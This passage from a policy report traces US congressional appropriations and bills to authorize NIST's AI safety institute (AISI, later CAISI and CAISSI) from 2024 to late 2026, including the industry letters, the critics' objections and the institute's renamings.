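House appropriators again proposed a cut for FY2027. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) reports that the committee approved its CJS bill 32 to 28 on 13 May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026) reports that the vote followed party lines and that members clashed over the cuts to science.

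Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) says that NIST would receive around $1 billion, a cut of $160 million. These figures are consistent with NIST's FY2026 funding excluding earmarks, which the cut would reduce from $1,184 million to $1,024 million, but not with the full FY2026 amount of $1.847 billion.

Most of the reduction would fall on research. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, a summary by the House Appropriations Committee's Democratic minority, lists $725 million for NIST's research outside earmarks, a cut of $119 million, or 14 per cent. The Democrats opposed the bill, but their figure is consistent with the $844 million NIST had for the same purpose in FY2026. The laboratories would get $32 million less than the House committee had proposed for FY2025, a proposal that never took effect. When the FY2027 bill left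 the committee, it still needed the approval of the full House and the Senate.

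## The attempt to write the institute into law

While Congress considered the FY2025 spending bills, many of the organisations behind the April letter also asked it to establish the institute by law. Committees in both chambers approved bills to do so in 2024, but neither became law. A House committee approved another in June 2026. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had passed a law establishing the institute, which by then had its third name.

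### Why supporters wanted more than money

Executive action had created AISI, so a president could have the Commerce Secretary close it or change its purpose without a vote in Congress. If a law required NIST to run the institute, a president could still neglect it but could not lawfully abolish it unless Congress repealed that law.

A statute would also have helped the institute get funding. House rules bar spending that no law has authorized, although the House often waives them. NIST already had general authority to research AI, so these rules did not stop Congress from funding AISI. But House appropriators had based their definition of NIST's core mission on laws that predated the institute, and an authorization would have given AISI's supporters a law to cite that specifically covered it.

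Companies had a practical interest too. A developer that gives government testers access to an unreleased model, or designs its safety checks around NIST's guidelines, benefits from knowing that the institute will still exist in a few years.

### The letters of July and October 2024

On 29 July 2024, ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council led a letter to the leaders of the two committees that oversee NIST: Maria Cantwell and Ted Cruz of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren of the House Science Committee. These committees write authorizations, while the April letter had gone to appropriators.

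The July letter's 49 signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the committees to prioritise writing AISI into law, but did not name a bill or a sum. A Senate Commerce Committee press release from Cantwell's side, *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, presented the letter as a call to pass her bill, which the committee was due to consider two days later.

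The coalition's argument was mainly commercial. It wrote that many businesses were holding back from using AI because they were unsure of the risks, and that voluntary standards would reassure them. Companies outside the technology industry had the most to gain, since few of them could develop their own tests. The coalition cited as a precedent NIST's Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide that some companies had used to win customers' trust. It also warned that without AISI the United States "risks ceding leadership" to countries that were developing their own AI standards.

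Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Information Technology Industry Council led a second letter on 21 October, this time to the party leaders of both chambers. By then each committee had approved a bill. The signatories asked the leaders to agree on a final version, provide resources for the institute and pass the law before the Congress ended in January. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called authorization "the single most important AI policy" that lawmakers could pass that year, according to ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*.

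The October letter has 66 signatories, 38 of which had also signed in July. Of the 28 new signatories, 22 were companies, including Google, Anthropic, AMD and Lockheed Martin. Google had not signed the April letter, so its signature in October is the clearest evidence that it supported NIST's AI safety work. Eleven July signatories did not sign again, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

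Both letters are better evidence of support for AISI than the April letter, because their signatories endorsed the institute itself.

### The Senate and House bills of 2024

The Senate bill was S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act. Cantwell and Todd Young introduced it in April 2024 with Democrat John Hickenlooper and Republican Marsha Blackburn. Young, a Republican, had organised the January request for $10 million. Democrat Ben Ray Luján and Republican Roger Wicker joined before the committee vote, so the bill had three sponsors from each party.

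S. 4178 would have authorized AISI to develop guidelines, tests and standards with companies and federal agencies. Its other provisions included AI testbeds shared with the national laboratories, prize competitions and cooperation with allies on standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July.

The House bill, H.R. 9497, was the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, who co-chaired the House task force on AI. It dealt mainly with the institute, which it would have renamed the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The House Science Committee approved it on 11 September.

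Both bills would have kept NIST's work voluntary. A company could decline to have its model tested, and NIST could not punish it for ignoring a guideline. The bills differed in scope and in the institute's name, but those differences look small enough to settle in negotiation.

Time was probably the larger obstacle. The October letter reached the party leaders 15 days before the election, and neither bill had received a floor vote. Republicans then won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. They had promised in their platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Cruz was in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, so Republicans who disliked the institute had good reason to wait. Both bills lapsed in January 2025.

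### The objections to the institute

Cruz was the most prominent critic on the Senate committee. He had argued that the United States should regulate AI as lightly as it had regulated the internet in the 1990s, and he saw Biden's executive order as a move towards heavier control. He also objected to federal efforts to make AI systems treat groups equally. At the July markup (the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it), the committee accepted his amendment against policies requiring developers to prevent unequal effects on protected groups.

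This second objection did apply to AISI, because the White House's FY2025 budget had listed guidance on detecting algorithmic discrimination among the institute's tasks. Supporters answered only the complaint about regulation, pointing out that NIST has no regulatory power. The July letter does not mention bias or discrimination. Republicans were also divided, since three on the committee were sponsoring the bill.

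The leaders of the House Science Committee were concerned instead about how AISI would award research money. In December 2023, Lucas, Lofgren and other senior members from both parties wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, expressing concern that NIST planned to fund outside AI safety research without explaining how it would choose the recipients. They also doubted the quality of the field, where researchers often cited one another and did not always revise their work in response to outside experts.

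More money was at stake three months later, when NIST requested an increase in AI funding, well over half of which would have gone to outside groups. NIST responded to the criticism by saying it was considering a competitive process for the awards. The committee leaders do not seem to have opposed the institute itself, since their committee approved H.R. 9497 nine months after their letter. An authorization also suited them because it would let Congress set conditions on how the institute worked.

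Free-market critics feared that voluntary guidance would turn into informal regulation. Government buyers could require companies to follow a NIST guideline, for example, or a court could treat it as the standard of reasonable care, even though Congress had never voted to make it binding. The critics had some grounds for this fear, because the White House had said that regulators could use AISI's guidance when considering new rules.

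Supporters of authorization could reply that a statute would limit the institute as well as protect it. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the successor to S. 4178, explicitly withholds new enforcement authority from NIST's director. The centre would assess AI systems using only public information or what companies chose to provide. These limits would keep NIST from becoming a regulator, but regulators, courts or customers could still rely on what it wrote.

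Some of the same critics worried that large companies would shape the institute's standards to suit themselves. The July coalition argued instead that a permanent institute would give companies of all sizes a voice. The 2026 bill would support this by requiring a consortium with members from universities, civil society and businesses large and small, which the director would have to consult at least quarterly.

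But the critics also have a point about the same bill, because it would let a company that supplied information decide for itself what was confidential, and the public could not obtain that material under the Freedom of Information Act. Developers probably would not share sensitive details on any other terms, but this secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to check whether the centre had been too lenient with a company.

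### Was the budget too small?

Other critics thought the government was doing too little. The day after the FY2025 request was released, the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for laws requiring safe AI, responded in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). The group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, welcomed the request as a step in the right direction but said it fell short of what the risks required. He contrasted the Commerce Department's $65 million for AI with the billions of dollars companies were investing in it.

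Green-Lowe counted $50 million of that as AISI's own money, but the institute's share would have been smaller, which strengthens his complaint. His comparison with private investment is less useful, because most of that money pays for chips, data centres and staff to build models, and the cost of building models is a poor guide to the cost of testing them.

The UK institute is a better benchmark because it does similar work. Supporters had compared its initial funding with AISI's in 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's annual budget of $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK. The gap is somewhat smaller in practice because the American centre can draw on NIST's other laboratories.

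The House Science Committee faced the same question in June 2026, when it considered Obernolte's new bill to authorize the centre. The bill would allow $20 million a year for FY2027 to FY2032, twice what appropriators had permitted for FY2026. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called this figure "insufficient" for the work the bill assigned and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

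The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also supported more than $20 million but did not want the sum to endanger the bill's progress. He promised to work on the figure before the bill went further. Appropriators would still have to provide the money, whatever the figure.

### From AISI to CAISI

The danger that supporters had described in 2024 became real on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. The revocation ended the order's instructions to NIST but did not close AISI, which kept its name for another four months.

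In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would stay in NIST and serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI systems, according to NIST (2025). At an awards ceremony in May, Lutnick had said that the government should be able to check whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

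Much of the work stayed the same. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, CAISI's tasks included developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and making voluntary agreements with developers. The centre would also evaluate AI systems with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. MacKenzie's post on ARI's website, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

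Lutnick also gave CAISI a new duty beyond testing. He instructed it to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and he wanted the United States to dominate international AI standards. Arguing against other countries' rules could make their governments less willing to trust the centre's findings about what models can do. Lutnick could add the task without asking Congress because no statute defined the institute's mission.

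### The bills of 2026

Young, Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper, the four senators who had introduced S. 4178, tried again on 26 February 2026 with S. 3952. The new bill would give NIST's director 90 days to establish the center under the name Lutnick had chosen, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems.

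The U.S. Senate text lists 17 functions for the centre. They include:

- supporting red-teaming, and setting up "blue-teaming", in which experts look for weaknesses in a system's security and help its owner to fix them;
- cataloguing the metrics that industry and universities already use for AI, and testing how well they work;
- developing ways to detect and label AI-generated content;
- examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear threats;
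- listing high-priority occupations for AI training, together with the Labor Department.

The centre would have to spread its budget across all of this work, and the section that creates it does not authorize a sum. A separate part of the bill would have NIST and the Energy Department run testbeds where developers could voluntarily submit models. That programme would end after seven years, while the centre would be permanent. Companies controlled by certain foreign governments could not use the centre's resources.

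Obernolte's House bill is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI.

Committee members added several duties by voice vote, including developing standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and researching how AI models reach their outputs. They also told the centre to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, withdrew a proposal to add child safety assessments. Obernolte withdrew one that would have lifted a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

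| Bill | Lead sponsors | Name for the body | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4178 (2024) | Cantwell, Young | AI Safety Institute | Approved by Senate committee, then lapsed |
| H.R. 9497 (2024) | Obernolte, Lieu | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Approved by House committee, then lapsed |
| S. 3952 (2026) | Young, Cantwell | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Introduced in February 2026 |
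| H.R. 9363 (2026) | Obernolte | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Approved by House committee, 29–0 |

The committee approved H.R. 9363 and nine other bills at the same markup. Seven of the ten would give NIST new work. One would have it track flaws in AI systems, and another would have it improve how data centres measure their energy and water use. Six weeks earlier, House appropriators had voted to cut NIST's research funding by 14 per cent.

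Obernolte was also pursuing a larger package with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft would combine a statute for CAISI with safety provisions for the most advanced models and a three-year federal override of state AI laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Including the centre in a major bill could bring its authorization to a vote sooner. But overriding state laws is far more contentious than authorizing the centre, so the package could also delay a proposal that had passed its committee unanimously.

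### The centre in late 2026

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. That month, some House Democrats called on Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

Meanwhile the administration renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows President Trump's effort to replace "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still describes the centre as industry's main point of contact, with "SI" in place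 of "AI". Neither of the bills introduced in 2026 uses the new name.

The Associated Press reported, in a story ABC News carried on 8 November, that the administration had hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. Two former officials told the agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could alter or suppress findings the technology industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

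The centre had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still issued general guidance. NIST was inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about evaluating "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using an AI system.

A statute might not have prevented this. S. 3952 as introduced would place the centre under NIST's director, which would make a permanent move to the White House harder. But it would only allow, not require, the director to publish combined results with the companies' identities removed.

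Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, as the 2024 bills did. Some groups have already turned to the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold the majority. In *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, Dille (2026) reported on 5 November that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, wanted the new majority to take up AI safety standards.
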